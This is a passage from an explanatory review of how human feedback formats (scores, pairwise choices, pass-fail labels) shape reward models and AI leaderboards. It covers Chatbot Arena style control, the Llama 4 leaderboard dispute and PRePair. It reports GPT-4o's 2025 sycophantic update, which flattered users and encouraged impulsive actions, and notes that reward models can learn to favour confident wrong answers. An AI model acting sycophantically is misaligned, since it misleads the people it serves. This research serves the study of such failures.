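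The different loss functions might have caused this reversal, so the researchers also converted the scores into preferences and trained a reward model on them with the pairwise loss. This model did slightly worse than the one trained on real choices when evaluated by choices (45% against 47.3%), but better when evaluated by scores (46% against 42.0%), so the labels themselves seem to matter. The effect was much weaker when the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on the selected answers instead of only selecting among 64. The two versions then differed by about 1 point in each evaluation, too little to distinguish from noise.

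### Why neither format can settle the matter

Suppose answer A has a quality of 1.0 and no polish, and answer B has a quality of 0.6 and one unit of polish. Raters give a unit of polish a weight of 0.6 when they compare answers and 0.2 when they score them. A reward model that has learned from comparisons gives B a reward of 1.2 and A a reward of 1.0, so it ranks B higher. One that has learned from scores gives B a reward of 0.8, so it ranks A higher. If people then evaluate the two answers, B wins when they compare and A wins when they score, so each evaluation method favors the reward model that learned from the same kind of judgment.

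The win rates would be the same if the extra 0.4 points were for a real merit that raters notice only when they compare, but B would then deserve to win. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs a measure that doesn't depend on either format, such as the share of selected answers that contain a factual error. Bansal and colleagues leave the effect on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) to future work. They also suggest that pass-fail feedback may suit mathematical proofs better, because each step is either correct or not.

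### Reward models trained on people's scores and preferences

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides a more even test. The researchers trained reward models on people's labels and evaluated them on pairs of answers in which the better one was known. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and four other qualities, then stated a preference. Because they had both answers in front of them throughout, the experiment can show the effect of scoring rather than choosing, but not the effect of seeing one answer rather than two.

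The difference between the two answers' helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the preference between them. This is much closer agreement than in Bansal and colleagues' data, perhaps because here the same person gave both judgments minutes apart.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 70B and tested them on RewardBench. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the better answer higher.

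| Training labels | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Scores, then weighted preferences | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The best model trained only on scores and the best trained only on preferences performed almost equally well, at 93.0 and 92.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the training uses all the information in the labels. Training on both worked slightly better than training on either alone, and further adjusting that model raised the result to 94.1.

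The model trained on preferences without their strength did better than the score-trained model on Reasoning, which pairs correct and incorrect solutions, and worse on Chat Hard, which includes deceptive LLMBar pairs. One would expect this if comparing responses made both errors and polish more noticeable. But the result depended heavily on the training method. Another way of using the strength of preferences gave 94.8 on Reasoning, below the score-trained model. The researchers also used RewardBench results to choose which version of each model to report, so differences of about a point mean little.

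The rating instructions help explain why strength matters. Raters were to call an answer "much better" if it was correct and the other wasn't. They were to use "slightly better" only when the answers were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well, which left minor points of clarity and formatting. A slight preference was thus about presentation by design. The weighted loss multiplies the ordinary pairwise loss by the strength $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3:

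$$L = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

A pair with one right and one wrong answer therefore counts three times as much as a pair that differs only in layout. If raters followed the instructions, this should make the reward model less sensitive to presentation. The overall result improved, but accuracy on Reasoning fell from 97.9 to 96.0, which would not be expected from this argument.

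The instructions also told raters to penalise unnecessary verbosity and, when two answers were otherwise equal, to prefer the shorter one. A language model found that the raters' written reasons mentioned correctness or completeness in 61% of cases and an authoritative or assertive tone in 0.3%. Wang and colleagues take the scarcity of stylistic reasons as a sign that the guidance worked. This is weak evidence, because raters, like the examiners, may not report such influences.

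### Length after training

Wang and colleagues also used their data to train language models, and measured the length of the models' answers on MT-Bench. Answers from the starting model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, averaged 1,729 characters. Those from three models trained directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model, averaged about 1,500. Two other models were trained on their own answers, which the best reward model scored. One of these averaged 1,843 characters, and the other, trained with the REINFORCE algorithm, averaged 2,200.

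Some models trained on the same preferences thus gave shorter answers and others gave longer ones. Comparing the answer lengths of score-trained and preference-trained models requires the same training algorithm for both; otherwise, the algorithm may account for the whole difference.

Longer answers weren't necessarily worse. When asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", every model in the researchers' list, including the starting model, answered two, except the one trained with REINFORCE. That model spelled out the word letter by letter and got three. Its extra text was more than presentation because it was the working that led to the right answer. However, the researchers chose this example, and their broader evidence for the longer answers comes from model judges, including one test that corrects for length.

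### Learning from pass-fail labels

Pass-fail ratings long had a practical disadvantage because popular training methods needed pairs of answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *KTO* (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which needs only single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. The method is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses from a reference point.

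Let $r$ be the logarithm of how many times more likely the model in training is to write the answer than the starting model was, and let $z_0$ be a reference level for that quantity. In the form given by *SLIME* (2026), a later paper on preference training, the loss for one answer is

$$\begin{cases} \lambda_D\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big) & \text{if the answer is desirable,} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if it is undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

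Training lowers the loss by making desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely. $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to these changes. Developers can adjust the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ to compensate when one kind of label is much rarer than the other.

To test whether the method depended on pairs, the KTO researchers started with paired data and discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers. That left one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones, most of which no longer had a partner. A Llama 7B model trained on the remaining data still matched or exceeded one trained with DPO.

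This is good evidence that a model can learn from unpaired labels, but it doesn't show that pass-fail ratings are less sensitive to presentation. The test's labels came from preference pairs, with the winner labelled desirable and the loser undesirable, so they already included any effect of comparing. A wrong answer could be labelled desirable because it beat another wrong one, and a right answer undesirable because it lost to another right one. Real pass-fail ratings avoid both problems when raters can recognise the right answer, and KTO makes it possible to train on them.

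Rubric scores can also be used as a reward. A model trained on them could learn to cover everything the rubric might mention, unless irrelevant material loses points. If most rubric items fail to separate excellent answers from intermediate ones, as in *JudgmentBench*, the scores would also give the model little guidance about the difference.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its rankings are the best-known use of pairwise comparison by the public, and they are based on votes that people cast without being given a criterion and that nobody checks.

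In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low compared with what many users reported. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength $\beta$, estimated from wins and losses. The new version, called style control, adds terms for differences in style:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}.$$

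Here $f_k$ is a response's length in tokens or its number of headers, bold passages or lists. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so a 20-token gap gives 0.02 between responses of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 between responses of 40 and 20. The coefficient $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly each feature is associated with winning.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the features have a standard deviation of 1 after rescaling, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises the chance of winning an otherwise even matchup from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists was higher, at 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

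| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

When LMSYS controlled for style on prompts it classed as hard, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 4th to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st. Style was correlated with votes strongly enough to affect the order of well-known models, though the model in 1st place stayed there.

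However, the adjusted ranking still doesn't measure substance alone. The equation gives each model its own strength, so the estimate of $\gamma$ depends on prompts where two models differ in style more or less than usual. A model may write more on such a prompt because it works through the problem step by step, as in the strawberry example. Voters who reward the better reasoning then raise the coefficient for length, and the adjustment removes some of the credit the model earned. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and calls the analysis observational.

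The adjustment can also remove too little of the effect of style. A model that wins votes by sounding more confident than it should keeps that advantage, because tone isn't among the four features. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later LMArena post, added emoji count and a five-step sentiment scale from very negative to very positive. LMArena repeats the warning that positive answers might also be better ones. Adjusting for style can't correct the ranking for factual errors that voters overlook.

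Style wasn't the only reason for GPT-4o-mini's original rank. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reports that in contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style with many lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused too often, which voters had good reason to punish.

The site has since expanded beyond text, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for October 2026 lists rankings for text, web development, images and agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). Arena still appears to maintain a style-controlled text ranking. When andreferretti pointed out on Hugging Face, in *Text style control is out of sync*, that a recent Gemini model was missing from the published data, an Arena employee added it. In 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced a category that counts only votes by the person who wrote the prompt, who knows what they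 were asking for but may not know the answer.

### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, and a version of its Maverick model took second place on the site, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this version was a variant optimised for conversation, not the model Meta had released. The leaderboard listed it as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which suggested that it differed from the released model but not how.

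LMArena published more than 2,000 of the variant's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. According to The Decoder (2025), the variant's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its policies and added the released version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules had not specifically forbidden customised models, and that Meta said it was experimenting with many versions.

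The episode shows that a developer can tune a model to win pairwise votes and that the tuned model can rank far above the one released to the public, but not how much of the difference came from length and formatting. Tripathi and colleagues moved models up their ranking by changing only the tone of existing answers, whereas the two Mavericks were different models and may have differed in substance too.

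Entering more models can also raise a company's highest score on a leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) finds that providers' highest scores on Chatbot Arena appear to correlate with how many models they release. Better-funded companies may build better models and more of them, but luck alone would also produce some correlation. If a company enters ten equally good models, the highest score will be on average about 1.5 standard errors above their true level. The same would happen with absolute scores, so it is an effect of competition rather than of pairwise comparison.

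### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback on GPT-4o

ChatGPT users can rate a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a pass-fail rating with no stated criterion. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

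OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

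Even a small weight on a new reward can have this effect. Suppose an agreeable answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the primary reward but 1.0 higher on the reward from thumbs. If the thumbs have weight $w$ and the primary reward has weight $1-w$, the agreeable answer comes out ahead when

$$w - 0.2(1-w) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when } w > \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

Training favours frankness below that weight and flattery above it. These invented numbers illustrate how a signal that OpenAI describes as often useful can help shift a model towards flattery.

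The case is a clear warning against assuming that people are immune to flattery when they rate one answer at a time, but it is much weaker evidence that the thumbs ratings caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI did not publish a comparison model trained without the thumbs ratings. It also didn't say how it collected the labels behind the primary reward, which could have been pairwise comparisons or absolute scores.

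Sycophancy is partly a matter of presentation, as when a model adds warm praise to an otherwise unchanged answer. But it can also change the content of the answer, as when the model agrees with a user's false belief or encourages an impulsive decision.

### What differed besides the format

The Arena votes and the ChatGPT thumbs ratings are hard to compare because the raters and their reasons for judging were different. The votes favored long, heavily formatted answers, and the thumbs favored agreeable ones. A visitor to Arena may be testing two anonymous models with a puzzle. A ChatGPT user may be asking for personal advice in the middle of a long conversation, with a system that remembers earlier ones. Someone who has just confided a plan has more reason to welcome agreement than someone testing models with a puzzle. Many ChatGPT users also never press either thumb.

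The developers' incentives differed as well. A company that enters a model on Arena wants a high public rank and can study which answers win. OpenAI was adjusting a product that 500 million people used each week. Raters were not required to judge correctness in either case, so the two cases do not show which format would reward wrong answers more often if they were.

OpenAI's tests came closer to a fair comparison. Before a release, the company tries a new model on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. For the April update, these tests seemed to show that users liked the model, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI reported only the overall impression and not the separate results, so readers can't tell whether users favoured the sycophantic model more when they rated single answers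 or when they compared two. Pairwise comparison may have failed to reveal the problem, as the thumbs ratings did.

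## Formats that combine scoring and comparison

Researchers have combined scoring and comparison to try to avoid a problem with each. Raters can't notice that two answers contradict each other when they score one at a time, but they may choose the more polished answer when they compare two.

| Procedure | The rater first sees | The rater records | Weakness it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
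| Reason about each answer alone, then choose | One answer | Notes on each answer, then a choice | Polish can outweigh a known flaw | Model judges only |
| Score side by side | Both answers | A score for each | One answer gives little sense of the scale | People and model judges |
| Collect scores and choices separately | One item, then pairs | Scores and choices | People use scales differently, and choices show no level | People judging paintings, and one model |
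| Check correctness, then choose | Both answers | A verdict on each, then a choice or tie | A wrong answer can win on style | People, but with no control group making plain comparisons |

### Reasoning about each answer alone

Jeong and colleagues found that model judges often described an answer's decisive flaw and then chose that answer anyway. They designed a procedure called PRePair to separate the analysis from the comparison:

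1. The judge reads the instruction and answer A, and writes an analysis of A.
2. In a fresh prompt, the judge does the same for answer B.
3. The judge reads the instruction, both answers and both analyses, and picks the better answer.

The judge never gives a score, so PRePair also works with models that don't reveal the probabilities behind their output.

In the earlier example about artificial intelligence, GPT-3.5 praised the list of uses for its breadth when it analysed the two answers together. When it analysed the list alone, it pointed out that the instruction asked for a single example, and it then chose the answer about the robot vacuum cleaner.

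The table gives accuracy on the deceptive pairs of LLMBar-Adversarial. In the fourth column, the judge analyzed each answer in PRePair's format, but with both answers in view.

| Judge | Separate scores | Plain comparison | Same format, both in view | PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not tested | 40.8% | 43.3% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 48.6% | 61.4% | 70.8% |
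| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

PRePair was more accurate than plain comparison by an average of 11 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 24.48% is the average relative gain. Writing the analyses with both answers in view helped much less, except for Llama, so most of the benefit seems to come from analyzing each answer separately. Llama's 61.4% with both answers in view is suspicious because it matches both Llama's accuracy with separate scores and the doubtful figure for plain comparison mentioned earlier. One of these may be a copying error.

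PRePair made almost no difference to GPT-4o, and separate scores were still about 2 points more accurate for both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Differences that small could be due to chance.

Methods other than isolation may also help a weak judge. When GPT-3.5 wrote its own criteria for each instruction before comparing responses, its accuracy rose to 53.9%, nearly as high as with PRePair. Using both methods raised it to 58.3%.

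On the ordinary answers in MT-Bench, PRePair agreed with human judgments about as often as plain comparison did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. It agreed less often for GPT-4o-mini (64.1% against 67.2%) and GPT-4 (65.3% against 67.9%). All four judges agreed with humans more often with PRePair than with separate scores, although ties probably lowered the agreement rate for separate scoring. PRePair thus kept most of comparison's advantage on ordinary answers while avoiding many of its mistakes on deceptive ones.

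PRePair needs three prompts per pair instead of one, and the last is longer because it includes the analyses. But the judge can reuse an analysis whenever the same answer appears in another pair. Comparing every pair of six answers takes 15 prompts with plain comparison, 45 with PRePair, and 21 with PRePair if the judge reuses its analyses.

Jeong and colleagues tested PRePair only on models. A human rater who makes notes on answer A and then reads answer B will remember A, so the second set of notes won't be fully independent of the first. A different person could write the notes on each answer, but then the person choosing between the answers might be influenced by how confidently each set was written.

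### Scoring both answers side by side

*RankME* (2018) tested side-by-side scoring with crowdworkers, who judged short texts that three systems had generated from structured data. Some workers used a 6-point Likert scale. Others used magnitude estimation, in which a reference sentence has a fixed score and a text that seems twice as good gets double that score. In the RankME method, workers also used magnitude estimation, but ranked the three systems' outputs against one another.

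The table shows the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement. Workers rated each criterion in a separate task.

| Criterion | Likert rating | Magnitude, one output | Magnitude, outputs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

RankME had the highest agreement on every criterion, but part of its advantage over Likert ratings comes from its different scale. The difference between the last two columns is the effect of seeing the outputs together, and it ranges from 0.03 for informativeness to 0.15 for naturalness.

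Informativeness, or whether the text includes all the useful information in the data, is the criterion closest to correctness and the one that matters most here. Side-by-side scoring improved agreement least on this criterion, possibly because workers could already check the text against the data and gained little from seeing other outputs. This explanation fits the evaluability hypothesis.

Separating the criteria mattered more. When workers rated all three criteria in one task, RankME's agreement on overall quality was only 0.10, and Likert ratings did best on informativeness, with 0.93 against RankME's 0.72. Rating everything at once also seems to let an impression of fluency affect other judgments. In the combined task, naturalness and overall quality correlated at 0.54 for Likert ratings and 0.28 for RankME. Both correlations were close to zero when workers rated the criteria separately.

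RankME can handle more systems. In *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), crowdworkers used it to judge 21 systems. They saw five outputs at a time and could rate them as tied.

Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) tested side-by-side scoring on model judges in *MENLO*. They collected 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties, and at least three people scored each pair from 1 to 5 on fluency, tone, local tone or local factual accuracy. Model judges then scored a held-out part of the data, either one answer at a time or both answers in the same prompt. The judges did not have to choose between answers in either condition, so any difference in results comes from seeing the second answer.

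The researchers measured the judge's agreement with the human scores by Macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 values for the five possible scores, each weighted equally. F1 combines precision, the share of answers the judge gave a score that humans had also given that score, with recall, the share of answers humans gave that score that the judge scored the same way.

| Judge | One answer | One answer, plus three scored examples | Both answers |
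|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.1 | 31.2 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3 | 23.3 | 29.5 |
| o3 | 26.5 | 27.9 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 29.6 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 38.5 |

Seeing both answers helped all eight judges, by 6.3 points for GPT-4.1 up to 12.4 for Qwen3-4B. Preferences inferred from the scores also matched human preferences more often, by 10 to 18 points. Showing judges a second answer without a score helped more than showing them three scored examples.

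Detailed scoring guidelines raised Macro-F1 by an average of 4.3 points when judges saw one answer, but by only about 1 point when they saw both answers. As in the CD changer experiment, a second option and a good description of the scale seem to partly substitute for each other.

These gains may be inflated because the people who supplied the scores also saw both answers, and a judge has an advantage when the evaluation uses the judge's own format, as with the reward models of Bansal and colleagues. Three of the four qualities concern language or tone, so the criterion here included much of what counts as presentation elsewhere. Wang, Zhang and Choi's results with side-by-side scoring were mixed for correctness and instruction-following.

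### Choices for the order, scores for the level

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected both scores and pairwise comparisons from the same experts. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After two days' rest, each expert compared 612 pairs of those paintings on each quality, with ties allowed.

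The experts agreed more closely when comparing than when scoring. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Each expert's comparison ranking used far more judgments than their score ranking, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when Zhao and colleagues converted the scores into preferences and looked at individual pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, was then 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for scores.

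The scores also show how differently people use a scale. Experts' averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s they gave ranged from 10% to 81%, even though every expert had studied reference paintings for each score and could look at them again at any time. Experts on different panels judged different paintings, so some of the range may reflect real differences in quality.

To combine the two kinds of judgment, Zhao and colleagues take the order mainly from the comparisons and the level from the scores that experts agreed on. For each category and quality, the procedure has three steps:

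1. Pick up to two paintings at each of the levels 2, 3 and 4, choosing those on whose scores the experts agreed most closely. These paintings are the anchors.
2. Estimate a strength $q_i$ for every painting from the comparisons, using Elo ratings. After each pass through the data, move each anchor 15% of the way towards a target strength $\bar q_i$ that corresponds to its score:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + 0.15\,(\bar q_i - q_i).$$

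3. Convert the strengths into scores between 1 and 5, with $a$ and $b$ chosen to fit the anchors:

$$\hat s_i = 1 + 4\,\sigma(a q_i + b).$$

A value of 0 for $aq_i + b$ gives a score of 3, and a value of 1.1 gives a score of 4. A painting whose comparisons place it halfway between these two values gets a score of about 3.5, even if the experts could give only whole points.

As a check, the researchers repeated the procedure with a version of the Bradley-Terry model. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.16 points with anchors and 0.28 without. The result therefore depends little on the statistical method, but the check does not show that the result is accurate, because both versions used the same comparisons and anchors.

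Applied to AI answers, this procedure could show that a winning answer is wrong. If the high anchor for the bus question were "38" and the low anchor were a wrong answer, comparisons with these anchors should place both "15" and "40" near the bottom. But raters who prefer a confident tone when they compare answers would still bias the ranking, and the anchors would only partly correct that bias.

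The comparisons took 108 hours of the experts' time and the scores took 7. Nobody tested whether spending more of those hours on repeated scoring would have closed the gap, as multiple marking did for the English essays. The experts always scored first so that the comparisons couldn't influence the scores. Scoring first may have changed how they compared, but we can't tell from this study.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on its own judgments of unlabelled paintings. Training on its separate scores gave a rank correlation of 0.557 with the experts' combined scores, and training on its majority preferences gave 0.628. Converting its preferences into scores first gave 0.709. The combined scores come largely from comparisons, which could have favoured that method, but the three versions ranked in the same order when the researchers used the experts' average scores instead.

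In an earlier paper, *Automatic Quality Estimation for Natural Language Generation* (2019), Dušek, Sevegnani and colleagues trained one network both to predict people's ratings and to rank pairs of texts. They made extra pairs by damaging a text to different degrees, and trained the network to rank the less damaged version higher. This improved the correlation with human ratings by 12% over the previous best result.

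### Correctness before preference

When raters only choose between two responses, their choice combines several reasons. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), 49.4% of raters' explanations for their preferences contained words associated with correctness, and 31.2% contained words associated with verbosity. One way to separate these reasons is to ask raters to judge the correctness of each response first, and to use their preference only when both responses get the same verdict.

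In *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), three paid experts judged pairs of answers to prompts that contained an image. They marked each answer as correct or incorrect and then said which was better, with ties allowed. The majority decided each question. If one answer was correct and the other wasn't, the pair became a test of correctness. If both were correct or both incorrect, it became a test of preference, and the researchers dropped it if the experts had no clear favourite.

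Four pairs of answers to the bus question show what such rules change. In the first pair, the rater prefers "15" because it has a fuller explanation, even though the rater knows the answer is wrong.

| Pair and preference | Forced choice | Choice with "tie" and "both wrong" | Verdicts first, then preference | Verdicts first, wrong pairs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain "38" against confident "15"; prefers "15" | "15" wins | "15" wins | "38" wins | "38" wins |
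| Clear "38" against muddled "38"; prefers the clear one | Clear one wins | Clear one wins | Clear one wins | Clear one wins |
| Confident "15" against hesitant "40"; prefers "15" | "15" wins | Both wrong | "15" wins | No label |
| Two nearly identical "38"s; no preference | Arbitrary winner | Tie | No label | No label |

Only a verdict corrects the first label, because a rater who is also offered "tie" or "both wrong" can still pick "15". Under Yasunaga and colleagues' rule, the third pair keeps its preference label even though both answers are wrong. Such labels are useful for measuring taste, but a reward model trained on them learns to favour confidence. Dropping pairs in which both answers are wrong avoids this but leaves fewer labels.

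The rule can't help if the rater believes the wrong answer. For a pair like the first one, suppose that raters approve 90% of right answers and, when the verdicts are the same, prefer the right answer 44% of the time, as in the second row of the earlier worked example. If the two verdicts are independent, the right answer gets the label 72% of the time when raters approve 41% of wrong answers, the lower of Wen and colleagues' false approval rates for passages. It gets the label 59% of the time when they approve 65%, the rate found after training. Both figures are better than 44%, but the benefit shrinks as wrong answers become more convincing. Independence is a simplification, since a careful rater would not approve both "15" and "38".

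At first, all three experts in Yasunaga and colleagues' study gave the same verdict on 61% of responses. Agreement rose to 75% when the researchers told them to look for major errors and omissions and ignore debatable points. For mathematics and specialist questions, the researchers already knew the correct final answer, and experts checked the reasoning in responses that had reached it. They rejected about 40% of these examples because the reasoning was flawed.

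The study tested eight model judges from 2024, and all of them agreed with the experts more often on preference than on correctness. GPT-4o, for example, matched 69.0% of the preferences and picked the correct answer in 62.6% of the general correctness pairs. A single accuracy figure for both kinds of pair would have hidden this difference. The preference and correctness pairs were different, though, and the correctness pairs may simply have been harder.

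*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule in an exploratory study of whether assistants adapt to a user's state, such as focus or tiredness. Two raters scored both answers for correctness and suitability, then chose one or declared a tie. A wrong answer got no credit for being preferred. The researchers work for the company that developed the signal describing the user's state, but the raters were independent of the company.

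On 120 pairs that both raters judged, chance-corrected agreement was 0.959 for correctness and only 0.551 for the winner. Nearly all the answers were correct, with average scores between 4.7 and 5, so this doesn't show that correctness is always easier to agree on. The rule also had few opportunities to change the outcome. When assistants received a correct or an incorrect description of the user's state, the answer based on the correct description won 57.9% of the time without the rule and about 57.5% with it.

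Neither study randomly assigned people to judge the same pairs with and without the rule, so the size of its benefit for human raters is unknown.

### Ties and "both wrong"

Some procedures let raters avoid an arbitrary choice. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators saw a reference answer and chose between "A", "B", "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge". They could consider length, fluency and formatting only if the answers were otherwise tied. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), raters marked whether each answer was plausible and whether its evidence supported it, and they could call a tie between two good answers or two bad ones. But they were otherwise free to pick their favourite, so an unsupported answer could still win.

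Ties are useful because people who judge the same pair twice don't always prefer the same answer. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged some pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Judgments of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on pairs that people had called "much better". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators have no real preference and answer only because the task requires it, and recommends excluding such labels or giving them less weight. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the researchers discarded pairs when an annotator couldn't tell which answer was better.

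A "both wrong" option matters even if annotators rarely use it. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators reviewed 400 situations and selected every acceptable reply, or none. Both rejected all the replies in 20 situations, and at least one did so in 46, whereas a forced choice would have recorded a winner in all of them.

Researchers don't have to throw ties away. The version of the Bradley-Terry model that Zhao and colleagues used gives two items with strengths $q_i$ and $q_j$ a chance of tying:

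$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\, e^{(q_i+q_j)/2}}{e^{q_i} + e^{q_j} + \nu\, e^{(q_i+q_j)/2}}.$$

If $\nu = 1$, two equal items tie a third of the time, and items two logits apart tie about a quarter of the time. A tie is therefore weak evidence that the items are close.

Ties also bring back one of the problems of scoring, because people differ in how readily they declare them. Among the painting experts, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and experts who declared more ties agreed less with the group. Zhao and colleagues suspect that frequent ties hid real differences in quality.
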